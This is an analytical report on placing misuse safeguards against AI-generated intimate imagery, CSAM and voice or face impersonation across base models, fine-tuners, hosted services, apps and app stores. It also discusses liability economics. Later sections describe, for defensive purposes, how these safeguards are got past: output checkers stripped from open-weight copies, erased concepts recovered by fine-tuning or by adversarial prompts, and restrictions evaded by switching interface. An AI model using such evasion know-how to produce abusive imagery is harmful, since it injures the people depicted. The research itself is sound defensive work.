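# Where misuse safeguards should sit across base models, fine-tuners and consumer apps

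## From base model to app: who handles one image or voice

Generative AI models produce pictures, video and speech on request. Some people use them to make sexual images of others without consent, to produce child sexual abuse material, or to imitate a real person's face or voice. A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop this or limit the damage, such as a filter that rejects nude photographs or an app-store rule against "undressing" apps. Several companies are usually involved between training a model and producing a fake, and each can apply only some safeguards. Deciding where a safeguard belongs starts with what each company does and what material it handles.

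### The misuse in question

Nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII) means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for images of identifiable adults. If the person shown is under eighteen, the image is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), regardless of consent. Some legal definitions of CSAM also include images in which no real child appears.

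Impersonation covers cloned voices and swapped faces that deceive an audience. *Deepfake Defences* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, distinguishes deepfakes used for fraud from those used for disinformation. A faked video call led a finance worker at a multinational firm to transfer £20 million to criminals. In a faked recording, London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, appeared to disparage Armistice Day parades.

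A company needs different knowledge to recognise non-consensual nudes, CSAM and unauthorised voice clones. Software can flag a nude body, but the picture doesn't show whether the person agreed to it. With CSAM, the difficulty is judging age, and sometimes deciding whether a stylised figure counts as a child. A cloned voice reading out bank details sounds the same whether or not the voice's owner authorised the recording.

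The harm also begins at different times. A fraudulent recording causes harm when it reaches the target, which leaves a little time to catch it. Mai and colleagues regard generating an NCII or CSAM image as a further victimisation, even before anyone shares it. Ofcom points out that an intimate fake can hurt the person shown even if every viewer knows it is fake, so an "AI-generated" label does little for that person.

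### The five layers

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, offers a convenient division of labour in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023). The guidance at first addressed only the companies that train large models, but an expanded edition now covers four parties: model providers, who train the models; model adapters, who train them further for a narrower purpose; model hosting services, which make them available; and application developers, who build them into products. Distribution platforms and users come after these.

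For misuse, the "hosting services" category needs splitting because it includes both sites that store model files for download and services that run models for their customers. A service that runs a model receives every request, while a storage site only handles the download. It therefore makes sense to count five layers: base model, fine-tune, hosted service, app and distribution. Storage sites can be grouped with fine-tunes, which make up most of what they carry.

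**Base model.** The maker trains a general model on a very large collection of data, at great expense, and then chooses how to release it. *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023) describes the two common routes. In one, the maker keeps the model on its own servers and lets others send requests through an application programming interface (API), a connection between one company's software and another's. Every input and output then passes through the maker's machines, and the maker can charge by subscription or by use, keep logs and cut off a customer.

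The maker can instead hand the model over once, by publishing its trained parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download, run and change. The maker of an open-weight model earns money indirectly, for example by selling computing power, support or a more advanced version. Stability AI and Runway released the image model Stable Diffusion this way, while OpenAI offered its similar model, DALL-E, through an API. The Partnership on AI notes that after an open release, the maker effectively has no way to shut down what others build from the weights.

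A **fine-tuner** takes an existing model and trains it on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular method because it produces a small add-on file instead of a whole new model. Mai and colleagues report that a few images and consumer hardware are enough to train a LoRA, and that the files circulate separately from the base model. A LoRA can teach a general image model to reproduce a particular person's face. Fine-tuners may sell the file, give it away or charge for the work, often through a model-hosting site such as Hugging Face or Civitai. Many products use a base model without fine-tuning.

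**Hosted service.** The operator runs a model on its own servers, either its own or another company's open-weight model, and charges for access. The operator receives each request and returns a picture or a recording. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) lists the controls these operators combine: prompt filters, refusals to return certain outputs, account limits, logs, and metadata showing where an image came from.

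**App.** The app developer supplies the upload button, menus and payment screen, and either pays to use a hosted model or runs one itself. It earns money from subscriptions, credits or advertising, and gives the user the finished picture.

**Distribution.** App stores, search engines, advertising networks, payment firms and web hosts bring the app to its users and keep it running. In *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) include them in a map of eleven kinds of technology behind AI-generated NCII, alongside datasets, models and interfaces. These companies make money from commissions, advertising sales and fees. They mostly deal with the app as a product and never handle the photograph, so their decision is whether to carry the app at all.

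One company can own several layers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a model provider and the operator of a chatbot. In the Grok scandal of December 2025, users of the social network X had a chatbot undress women and girls in photographs. The model, the chatbot and the social network were under the same ownership, which is why Ding and colleagues distinguish between the different things the name "Grok" can refer to. In January 2026 X restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through the Grok website and mobile app. A company that owns several layers doesn't have to negotiate safeguards with a supplier, but restricting one interface still leaves the others open.

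Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang write in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that when one firm holds many layers, accountability may become simpler, but outsiders see less of what happens and control is more concentrated.

### One face swap, followed twice

A face swap starts from two pictures, one of the face to insert and one of the body or scene to put it in. Recent software learns a representation of the face that preserves the person's identity, then generates the scene with that face, adjusted to match the lighting. Suppose a user has a colleague's profile photo, a nude picture of a stranger, and a face-swap app sold for making jokes among friends.

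In the **hosted version**, the app relies on a model that another company runs.

1. The user selects both pictures. They are still on the phone, and the app's own software could check them there and stop.
2. The app sends them to the developer's server. The developer can examine both pictures, knows which account sent them, and can refuse.
3. The server forwards them to the hosted model, sometimes through a gateway, a company that resells access to many models over one connection. In *Localize, Don't Beautify* (2026), a study of cosmetic-surgery previews, synthetic faces travelled to the image-editing models through a gateway called fal.ai. A gateway holds the pictures briefly and could also refuse them.
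4. The model's operator receives the pictures together with the developer's credentials, but ordinarily not the name of the person holding the phone. It can screen the pictures, run the model, screen the result and withhold it. If abuse continues it can cut off the developer, which also cuts off every innocent user of the app. xAI has introduced an identifier for individual requests to help it attribute abuse of its API, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*.
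5. The finished picture returns by the same route, and each company on the way has one more chance to check it.

In the **self-run version**, the developer has already downloaded an open-weight model. The hosting site may have recorded the download, but it has no further role. The user's pictures go only to the developer's server, so the developer is the only company that sees them and can refuse this particular request. The firm that rents out the server could close the developer's account, but it does not normally inspect what the model is doing. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) observes that a model maker who releases only a downloadable model cannot store the requests or the generated images.

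The developer can also put the model inside the app so that it runs on the phone. The photographs then stay on the device, and no company sees them. A filter can still run beside the model and block nude pictures, but the developer may have no record of what it blocks, and someone who knows how to modify the app may be able to remove the filter.

Processing faces on the device seems to be less common than processing them in the cloud. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) counted 81 apps whose privacy policies describe processing faces in the cloud and 17 that process them on the device. "Cloud" could mean the developer's own server or another company's hosted model, so if a policy gives no more detail, readers can't tell how many companies could have refused to process the image.

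| Party | App calls a hosted model | App runs the model on its own server | App runs the model on the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Sees the app only; can reject it | Sees the app only; can reject it | Sees the app only; can reject it |
| App developer | Sees both pictures; can refuse | Sees both pictures; can refuse | Sees neither; can build in a filter |
| Gateway, if there is one | Sees both pictures; can refuse | No part | No part |
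| Operator of the hosted model | Sees both pictures; can refuse | No part | No part |
| Model-hosting site | No part, unless the operator got its model there | Sees a download; can remove the file | Sees a download; can remove the file |
| Maker of the base model | Sees the pictures only if it also operates the model | Sees nothing; can act only before release | Sees nothing; can act only before release |

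Whoever controls the computer a model runs on controls each request to it. Relatedly, Srikumar and colleagues say that model providers and hosting services that run models for users can monitor use much as an app developer can, even though they sit at different layers.

Voice cloning takes the same routes. A customer supplies a text and a recording of a speaker, and receives audio of the text in that speaker's voice. The operator of a hosted voice model has both the recording and the text, so it can ask whose voice it is and notice if the text is a plea for an urgent bank transfer. If the customer runs an open-weight voice model at home, no operator can do either.

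### Two kinds of user

An interface-only user can use an app or a website but cannot install or change a model. Daffalla and colleagues call this person "UI-bound" (UI stands for user interface). When the app refuses a request, the user's only remaining option is to look for an app that does not.

Other users can download an open-weight model, add a LoRA of a specific person, switch off any separate filter and run it on their own computer, without a hosted service or app store. The remaining obstacles are any safeguards the maker built into the model itself and any difficulty in finding the files.

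The size of this group is uncertain. In 2023, Küspert and colleagues wrote that computing power was so expensive and scarce that some developers could not even load an open model, but LoRA training can now run on consumer hardware. The Partnership on AI says it is unclear how much users prefer cloud versions to running models locally.

Skilled users can also make misuse possible for interface-only users. A skilled user can train a LoRA of a real person and upload it to a site that also runs models in the browser. Unless the site intervenes, interface-only users can then produce the same images with a few clicks. A filter in an app may therefore stop everyone who depends on the app, even if it does nothing to stop the person who trained the LoRA.

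### Prevention, detection and liability

Prevention, in the strict sense, means the harmful output is never created. The app rejects the nude picture, or the operator withholds the result before anyone receives it. Detection and removal begin once the output exists, when somebody finds it, takes it down and perhaps closes the account behind it. Liability comes afterwards, when a court or regulator makes someone pay or punishes them.

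The Partnership on AI sorts its recommendations under "prevent", "detect" and "respond". It counts licences that forbid harmful use as prevention, along with watermarks, which are signals hidden in an image to show its origin. A user who ignores a licence still gets the image, though the model's owner then has grounds for a legal claim. A watermark helps to trace an image that somebody has already made. Anyone comparing two companies' "preventive" measures should therefore ask what happens to a user who carries on regardless.

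The same question applies to the division of work that Srikumar and colleagues suggest for NCII. They would have model providers screen training data, providers and adapters build in content filters, hosting services moderate models tailored to NCII, and app developers add detection and a way for users to report abuse. Social networks would limit the spread. Screening and filtering can be prevention in the strict sense. Removing a tailored model from a hosting site only stops people who have not yet downloaded it from making images with it, and users usually report an image after it has been made.

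The company held liable need not be one that could have refused the request. Legal categories, such as "provider" and "deployer" in the EU AI Act, also need not match the layers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects to placing the full burden on any one party, because no single actor understands the whole chain and the one that paid would answer for matters outside its knowledge and control. But the threat of liability can also lead companies to prevent misuse. A base-model maker that fears a claim may screen its training data more carefully before the next release, and an app developer may buy a nudity filter. The threat works only on a company that a court can reach and that can still change something, and it does nothing about weights that people have already downloaded.

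## Four tests of whether a layer can prevent misuse

A company can prevent a fake only if it can act before the fake exists. That depends on sight (what the company receives), control (what it can refuse or change), durability (whether somebody else can undo its safeguard) and coverage (how much of the abuse passes through it). Whether a court could make the company pay is a separate test, and a different company often meets it.

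### Sight, control, durability and coverage

Sight is what a company can tell about the content, the person depicted and the user's intent. A company may be able to tell one without the others. The operator of a hosted image model, for example, can recognise a nude body without knowing whose it is or whether that person agreed. A single request rarely reveals intent. If an account uploads forty women's faces in one evening, the operator has much more evidence of intent than any single upload would provide.

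Control is the power to refuse a request, revoke access or patch the model after release. A maker that has published the weights can still release a safer version, but it can't make anyone switch. Courts faced a similar problem with file sharing. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) describes peer-to-peer networks that often had no central website or service left to shut down. Zittrain expected pressure to shift to software developers, who might have to write programs they could recall or alter after users obtained them. Nobody can recall downloaded model weights in that way.

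Durability depends on whether someone further down the chain can remove the safeguard. Users can't remove a filter that runs on an operator's server, but a filter built into a phone app or supplied with an open-weight model only stops people who can't remove it. Removal is harder to fix than evasion. If a user gets a nude picture past a server's filter by rewording the prompt, the operator can improve the filter the next day, but the maker can't restore a filter that a user has deleted from a private copy.

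Coverage is the share of misuse that passes through the layer. It is the hardest of the four to measure, because nobody knows how many fakes are made, and a person running a model at home leaves no record with any company. Coverage can also shrink after a safeguard is added if blocked users move to another tool, which is called displacement.

A company can do well on one test and badly on another. *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2024) compares the intermediaries that could act against harmful material online. Web hosts know a good deal about what their customers publish, but there are so many hosts that a rejected customer can easily move. A content delivery network speeds up a site by keeping copies close to its users, so if the network drops the site, the material stays online but loads more slowly. A large share of misuse may depend on an open-weight model,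 but after release its maker cannot see or control how the model is used, so the maker's ability to prevent misuse depends on how durable the built-in safeguards are.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

Researchers disagree about whether safeguards should start with the model. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that defences against misuse belong mainly elsewhere, because harm depends on context that the model does not have. In one of their examples, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. To be sure of refusing phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the defences where attackers use the output, in this case through email scanners and lists of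 dangerous links.

They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as AI-generated CSAM. At first they also made an exception for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), but they changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. The only way to refuse all NCII is to refuse all intimate images. They still think refusing all nudes is worthwhile, and many developers have chosen to do so. Refusing nudes inconveniences innocent users far less than refusing emails.

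The same comparison shows a difference between face swaps and cloned voices. A face-swap app that doesn't know whether the person pictured has consented can reject every nude picture and still sell harmless jokes. A voice cloning service has no such rule available, because refusing every clone that might be unauthorised would mean closing the service, so somebody has to find out whose voice it is.

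The case for starting with safeguards in the base model is that far fewer companies make base models than apps. A safeguard in the model can reach every product built on it, and a regulator can inspect a handful of laboratories more easily than hundreds of small developers, some of whom may close and reopen under another name.

This argument is persuasive for hosted models, whose operators can refuse requests from every app that uses them. For open weights, it depends on how hard the safeguard is to remove, since each of those many developers is free to try. App stores are another small group in the chain. Most phone users get their apps from Apple's or Google's store, so a regulator looking for a few companies to supervise could start there instead.

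In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a short reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Cullen (2024) argues that some interventions make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that ruling out either entirely is unhelpful. Given the exception for CSAM, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. The cases differ in whether someone can recognise the forbidden output from its content alone.

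Narayanan and Kapoor also propose standards for the layer in between, under which anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should monitor and report misuse. They consider it easier to review an account that has made hundreds of requests than to judge each request as it arrives, and an attack that has already happened can serve as evidence of intent. Such reviews would help against a fraudster who needs many recordings. But if generating a nude image of someone is itself an injury, as Mai and colleagues maintain, they come too late for the first person whose photograph a user turns into a nude.

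Safety engineers draw a similar line. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) use "upstream" for work on a general model, apart from any particular use, and "downstream" for assessing a system where it will operate, such as a self-driving car on roads with a known layout and speed limit. *Position* (2026), a paper on placing hard limits on what models may do, recommends combining controls on the training data, the model's weights and the deployed system, because each fails in characteristic ways when used alone. But one developer may own all three, so the advice doesn't settle how separate companies should divide the work.

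### Marginal risk

Before asking a model maker to change or withhold a release, it helps to know how much risk the release would add. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a framework for assessing this marginal risk, which Narayanan and Kapoor summarise. It compares the risk from a release with the risk from existing models and from technology other than AI, and takes account of existing defences. The group judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated detection of software vulnerabilities and substantial for NCII. The judgement about software applies to the models of early 2024. Photo-editing programs could already produce fake nudes, so the marginal risk for NCII depends on how much skill, time and money a model saves.

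One objection is that the baseline moves. If ten releases in a row each raise abuse by 5 percent over the level before, each increase looks minor, but the total after the tenth is 63 percent higher. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, avoids this problem.

Another difficulty is that if nobody has measured the existing abuse, a maker can call its addition small and a critic can call it large, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Totals can also obscure harm to individuals. A LoRA trained on one woman's face hardly changes the number of fake nudes in a country, but it may increase the number depicting her from none to hundreds.

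### Finding a party that can pay

A company passes the liability test if a court can identify it and enforce a judgment against it, and it has the money to pay. Law and economics, the study of how legal rules affect behaviour, helps explain when making a company pay also makes people safer.

The starting point is the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the cheapest cost avoider. Several parties could often have prevented the same harm, and responsibility should fall on whichever can reduce it most cheaply. Calabresi looked for the activity that could most readily be replaced by a substantially safer one. *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) applied this thinking to strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness.

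Rosenzweig breaks the search into six questions: who understands the risk, who has better means of avoiding it, who can use that knowledge efficiently, who would block the smallest amount of innocent material, who can get others to change their behaviour, and who can act with precision. Rosenzweig says the data for a quantitative answer do not exist, so the figures in the following example are only illustrative.

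Suppose a face-swap app will cause an expected loss of 100 unless somebody acts. The app's developer could prevent the loss for 10 by adding a nudity filter, the app store for 15 by testing the app, and the model maker for 200 by retraining its model. The developer is the cheapest avoider, and it will spend the 10 if it expects to pay the full 100 otherwise.

Now suppose the loss is rare but large, a 1 percent chance of 10,000. The expected loss is still 100, but the developer has only 500 to lose, so its expected bill is 1 percent of 500, or 5. It has no reason to spend 10 to avoid a bill of 5. The store can pay in full and does have a reason to spend 15, so the duty should move to the store.

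| Party held liable | Cost of prevention | Expected bill if it does nothing | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| App developer with ample assets | 10 | 100 | Prevent |
| App developer with assets of 500 | 10 | 5 | Do nothing |
| App store | 15 | 100 | Prevent |
| Model maker | 200 | 100 | Pay |

A party is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full amount it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) models how this affects the care a party takes. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L the loss if an accident happens. The efficient level of care minimises x + p(x)L. Under strict liability, a party that is indifferent to risk and has assets y, smaller than L, instead minimises x + p(x)y, so it takes too little care, or none if y is small enough. Liability can still affect a party that couldn't cover the whole loss.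 The developer in the example would buy the filter once its assets passed 1,000, a tenth of the possible damage.

The legal rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, a party that has taken proper care owes nothing, whereas under strict liability it pays for any harm that still occurs. Suppose that the filter only cuts the chance of harm from 1 percent to 0.4 percent, and that the developer has assets of 1,200. Under strict liability, its expected cost is 12 without the filter and 14.80 with it (10 for the filter and 4.80 in damages), so it won't install the filter. Under a negligence rule that treats installing the filter as proper care, the developer can spend 10 to avoid an expected 12 in damages, so it installs the filter. For small developers, a clear duty to use a particular safeguard may therefore prevent more harm than strict liability for every fake.

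Shavell considers several other remedies. Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can check the insured party's precautions, as it might with an installed filter. If it can't, the insured party may take even less care. A minimum asset requirement keeps out small firms that could have covered the expected harm. Direct regulation depends on the regulator's ability to devise suitable rules, and imprisonment is costly to society. The law can also extend liability to another party that has assets and can control the first party's actions.

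Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) uses the term gatekeeper liability for liability placed on private parties who could disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with it. Kraakman was concerned with lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud, but app stores also fit the description to some extent, since they can refuse to carry an app. Zittrain reports that Kraakman thought this liability suitable under four conditions: the misconduct is serious and practicable penalties can't deter it, gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to intervene, they can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost, and they can stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has.

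Reliability is the difficult condition for a store to meet. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, says that success against intentional wrongdoing depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can avoid honest gatekeepers. If half the abuse can move from the app to a website, spending 15 lets the store prevent a loss of 50 instead of 100, which is still worthwhile.

The store's own motive to prevent misuse is weak too. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations For Platform Liability*, argue that market incentives don't lead platforms to prevent enough harm, partly because many victims are outside the platform's network and partly because platforms earn money from user engagement. The woman in the photograph, for example, is not the face-swap app's customer. A legal threat can strengthen the store's motive only if it is credible. If victims win compensation in one case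 out of ten, the store's expected bill falls from 100 to 10, which is less than the 15 it would spend on tests. Spier and Van Loo would consider the danger of discouraging useful services when choosing between fault-based and strict liability and when setting damages, but they don't accept it as a reason for broad immunity.

Liability can even discourage a company from monitoring for misuse. Kraakman describes a problem that the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen identified in 1994. A firm that monitors its staff prevents some misconduct but also gathers information that makes it more likely to be found liable, so under strict liability it may prefer not to monitor. An app developer could likewise keep no logs or move the processing onto the phone. Making the company liable for failing to take reasonable monitoring steps removes much of the incentive to avoid monitoring.

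The model maker in the example would not spend 200 to avoid a bill of 100. If a court held it liable, it would pay and leave the model unchanged, so victims would receive compensation while the fakes continued. If it expected to earn less than 100 from releasing the model, it would choose not to release it, which would prevent the loss but also every harmless use of the model.

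## Safeguards built into open-weight image models

The maker of an open-weight image model gives up control of it on release, so any safeguard has to be in place by then. The maker can leave material out of the training data, retrain the model to remove a concept, ship a filter, hide a watermark in the generated images or attach a licence. Some of these measures change the weights, and a user must train the model further to undo them. Others are code or legal text that comes with the weights, which a user can remove or ignore.

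### How the model works

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, which a denoising network uses at every step to estimate which part of the current image is noise. The network works on a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder expands the final result into pixels. Developers usually train only the denoising network from scratch and reuse existing versions of the other parts, according to *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025).

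The developer adds noise ε to a captioned picture and trains the network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture z, the step t and the encoded caption c. Training minimises the squared error ‖N(z, t, c) − ε‖² over millions or billions of pictures, where N(z, t, c) is the network's estimate.

Removing illegal images from the training data is not enough to prevent illegal output, because a trained network can combine things that appeared only separately in that data. Creţu and colleagues point out that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual content may be able to produce CSAM even if its training data contained none.

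| Safeguard | Where it acts | Where it lives |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Training data | Weights |
| Concept erasure | Denoising network or text encoder | Weights |
| Tamper-resistant training | Denoising network, sometimes the decoder | Weights |
| Decoder watermark | Decoder | Weights |
| Output checker | Finished picture | Code beside the weights |
| Licence | The user's conduct | Legal text |

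### The checker in Stable Diffusion 1 and the filter in version 2

Stable Diffusion 1 came out in August 2022 with an output checker, a small separate model that examines each finished picture. It converts the picture to a list of numbers and compares them with stored values for sexual concepts. If they match too closely, the user gets a blackened or placeholder image instead (*HOSE*, 2026).

A checker does not alter the images it passes, so its drawbacks come from its mistakes. In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) compared a newer pair of detectors with the majority verdict of three people on 250 images. For nudity, the detectors wrongly flagged 12 percent of the safe images and missed 10 percent of the unsafe ones. A stricter setting would miss fewer unsafe images but block more safe ones.

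Users can leave the checker out of their own copies, so it mainly saves app developers who want to block nudity from having to find a filter themselves.

The developers trained version 1 on images from LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned pictures on the web. LAION, the nonprofit that compiled it, had tried to remove CSAM by searching for keywords and for the digital fingerprints of known images, but fingerprint matching can't detect images that nobody has identified and recorded. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the list still contained links to CSAM. Outside checks confirmed more than a thousand images. LAION took the list offline, but developers had already released models trained on it.

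LAION had also scored each picture on how likely it was to be sexually explicit. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI left out the high-scoring pictures. Many users complained that it drew people badly, and within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. According to Creţu and colleagues, researchers were still able to obtain sexually explicit images from the version 2 models later. Version 1 also remained available, and Creţu and colleagues chose its design for their experiments because it is popular with people who generate CSAM.

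### Filtering the training data

Modern filters don't have to remove many images. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a paper on faster image models, kept only images with a LAION score below 0.2, a threshold it describes as conservative. More than 90 percent of the collection passed.

It was unclear until recently how much such a filter achieves, because commercial models differ in more than their data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model repeatedly on sets of synthetic images, varying only the size of the set and the share of unsafe images. "Unsafe" covered nudity, sexual content, violence, weapons, self-harm and other categories. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them for unsafe images, and used automated classifiers to judge the results.

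| Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of generated pictures |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the unfiltered collection) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering did not measurably change image quality or how well pictures matched their prompts. For innocent prompts, about 1 percent of each model's pictures were unsafe, with or without filtering. Filtering reduced unsafe pictures only for prompts that sought them, which are the prompts misuse safeguards are meant to address.

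The share of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 26.2 percent of output was unsafe when the training set had one million images, and 20.6 percent when it had nearly eight million. A developer with a very large training set can therefore benefit from a filter even if the filter misses thousands of unsafe images.

But even with the cleanest training collection, from which Friedrich and colleagues had removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, 13.6 percent of the generated pictures were unsafe. A filtered collection of real web photographs gave 23.1 percent. The researchers attribute the remaining unsafe pictures to the model's ability to combine safe elements into unsafe scenes. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version trained to lose unsafe associations, reduced the share of unsafe pictures from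 16.6 to 9.6 percent.

Filtering had a stronger effect on nudity and sexual content than on hate or self-harm, which is encouraging for the misuse considered here. However, the experiment did not test for CSAM or NCII, and could not legally have used CSAM. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models and supplied computing power for the experiment.

Creţu and colleagues tested a filter aimed specifically at CSAM. Because a model can combine children with sexual content, a developer has to filter out at least one of the two, and the team chose to filter out children. An earlier group filtered out all people and could not get the resulting model to draw a person, but few customers would want such a model.

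The first obstacle was detecting children in pictures. Creţu and colleagues compared more than 20 methods, and the best found 93.9 percent of the pictures containing children in a test set but wrongly flagged 35 percent of those without. In a collection of 34 million pictures, their chosen filter missed an estimated 519,000 pictures of children.

The researchers then trained models from scratch on unfiltered data and on data filtered to remove images of children. As a lawful substitute for CSAM, they asked for a child wearing glasses, and human raters judged whether the pictures showed one. With the filtered models, 12 or fewer prompts were enough for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. If each prompt has the same independent chance of success, needing 12 corresponds to a success rate of a little over one in five. Filtering made the children look about seven years older than those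 from the unfiltered models. It also made one model worse at drawing playgrounds, presumably because most of the playground pictures in the original data contained children and were removed.

### Training the model to lose a concept

Concept erasure retrains a finished model so that a word such as "nudity" no longer produces the corresponding picture. It costs far less than training a new model on cleaner data. Some methods need only a text description of the concept, while others also need example images, according to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025).

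A common approach uses the original model as its own teacher. Let N₀ be the original network, N the network in training, c the unwanted concept and ∅ an empty prompt. In simplified form, the version that Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, use sets a target

T = N₀(z, t, ∅) − λ[N₀(z, t, c) − N₀(z, t, ∅)]

and then minimises ‖N(z, t, c) − T‖².

The expression in square brackets is how much the concept changes the original network's estimate. The target is the estimate for an empty prompt minus that change multiplied by a chosen strength λ. Suppose one number in the estimate is 0.2 for the empty prompt and 0.5 for "nudity". With λ = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. The retrained network therefore moves away from the concept whenever a prompt mentions it.

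How much a safeguard reduces image quality depends heavily on the method. Alam and colleagues applied eleven methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and scored each from 0 to 1 for safety and for image quality, with quality measured relative to the other methods. EraseDiff scored 0.988 for safety but only 0.050 for quality, while RECE scored 0.938 for safety and 0.934 for quality.

Erasure often weakens when somebody trains the model further, even on harmless pictures. *Safety Alignment Backfires* (2024) reported this problem for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service and for ordinary users who weren't trying to restore erased content. Li and colleagues have since measured it for seven methods, including their own. They erased the concept "gun" from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. With ESD, a widely used method from 2023, the success rate for generating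 a gun rose from 2 to 24 percent. With prompts designed to defeat the erasure, it rose from 20 to 51 percent.

Li and colleagues trace the recovery to attention heads, the components through which the prompt influences the picture. Some heads hardly change during ordinary fine-tuning. If the erasure has altered them, later training tends to bring their output back towards the original. Their method, SHACE, leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and edits elsewhere. After the same fine-tuning on dog pictures, the model's success rate at generating guns rose from 0 to 6 percent with SHACE, compared with 0 to 34 percent without protecting any heads.

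In Alam and colleagues' comparison, the methods also differed widely after harmless fine-tuning. On general pictures, RECE scored 0.980 for robustness, UCE 0.942 and FMN 0.149. The language of the captions also mattered. ESD's score fell from 0.684 with the general pictures to an average of 0.291 with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French and Hindi.

The ranking of these scores is more informative than their size, because a model that did not change would score 0.5 under the formula 1/(1 + e^Δ), where Δ is the increase in harmful output. Image quality improved in all eleven cases, which is more worrying for an honest fine-tuner. A developer who checks only whether the pictures look good would think the update had succeeded and might release a model that has lost its safeguard.

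*Safety Alignment Backfires* suggests a remedy for cooperative fine-tuners. The maker keeps the suppression in a separate add-on file, which the fine-tuner detaches during training and reattaches afterward. Somebody who wants the erased material would not reattach the file. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor existing ones offer a general guarantee against deliberate relearning.

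### Making a model harder to retrain

Tamper-resistant training, also called immunization, is meant to hinder deliberate relearning by leaving the network in a state where further training on the unwanted concept makes little progress.

Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025), in *GIFT*, alternate between two kinds of training step. One is ordinary training on safe pictures, which preserves quality. The other uses examples of the unwanted concept and minimises

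L = −(error on the unwanted concept) + β × (distance of the network's internal signals from random noise),

where β sets the balance between the two terms. The minus sign rewards the network for doing badly on the concept. The second term is there because a network can produce poor pictures and still hold most of the relevant information in its inner layers, where fine-tuning can recover it.

GIFT, a method for making image models resist harmful fine-tuning, was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 26 objects, ten art styles and a small set of pornographic images. A model that had Van Gogh's style erased with ESD recovered it within about 100 steps of fine-tuning. The GIFT model resisted until about step 600. After that it produced pictures resembling the ones used for fine-tuning, but could not apply the style to a new subject such as a cat. An older method, IMMA, resisted longer and returned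 only noise, but it did much more damage to the model's ability to draw harmless subjects and learn new ones.

These results are promising for small training sets and short runs, but they are weak evidence of how the safeguards would hold up against an attacker with more pictures and time. *Patronus* (2025) extends the approach to the decoder and trains it to return a blank picture for unsafe material, even after attempts to retrain it.

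Defences against harmful fine-tuning also pose a commercial difficulty, because customers choose open weights partly for the ability to adapt them. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the announcement of an open-weight model with 5.6 billion parameters, advertises a base version specifically for fine-tuning. The company also sells customisation of its larger models. Its *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) offers businesses licensed FLUX weights that they can train on their own products or visual style. A defence that made harmless fine-tuning noticeably worse, as IMMA does, would damage a feature the company is selling.

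### Watermarks and licences

Developers can build watermarking into an image model's code or its weights. The scripts released with Stable Diffusion 1 added an invisible watermark to each finished picture, but users could skip that step. Watermarking built into the weights is harder to avoid, because the developer trains the model's decoder to put a hidden pattern into every picture. Stable Signature, a method that researchers at Meta and Inria published in 2023, works this way. A separate detector can read the pattern, often even after someone has cropped the picture.

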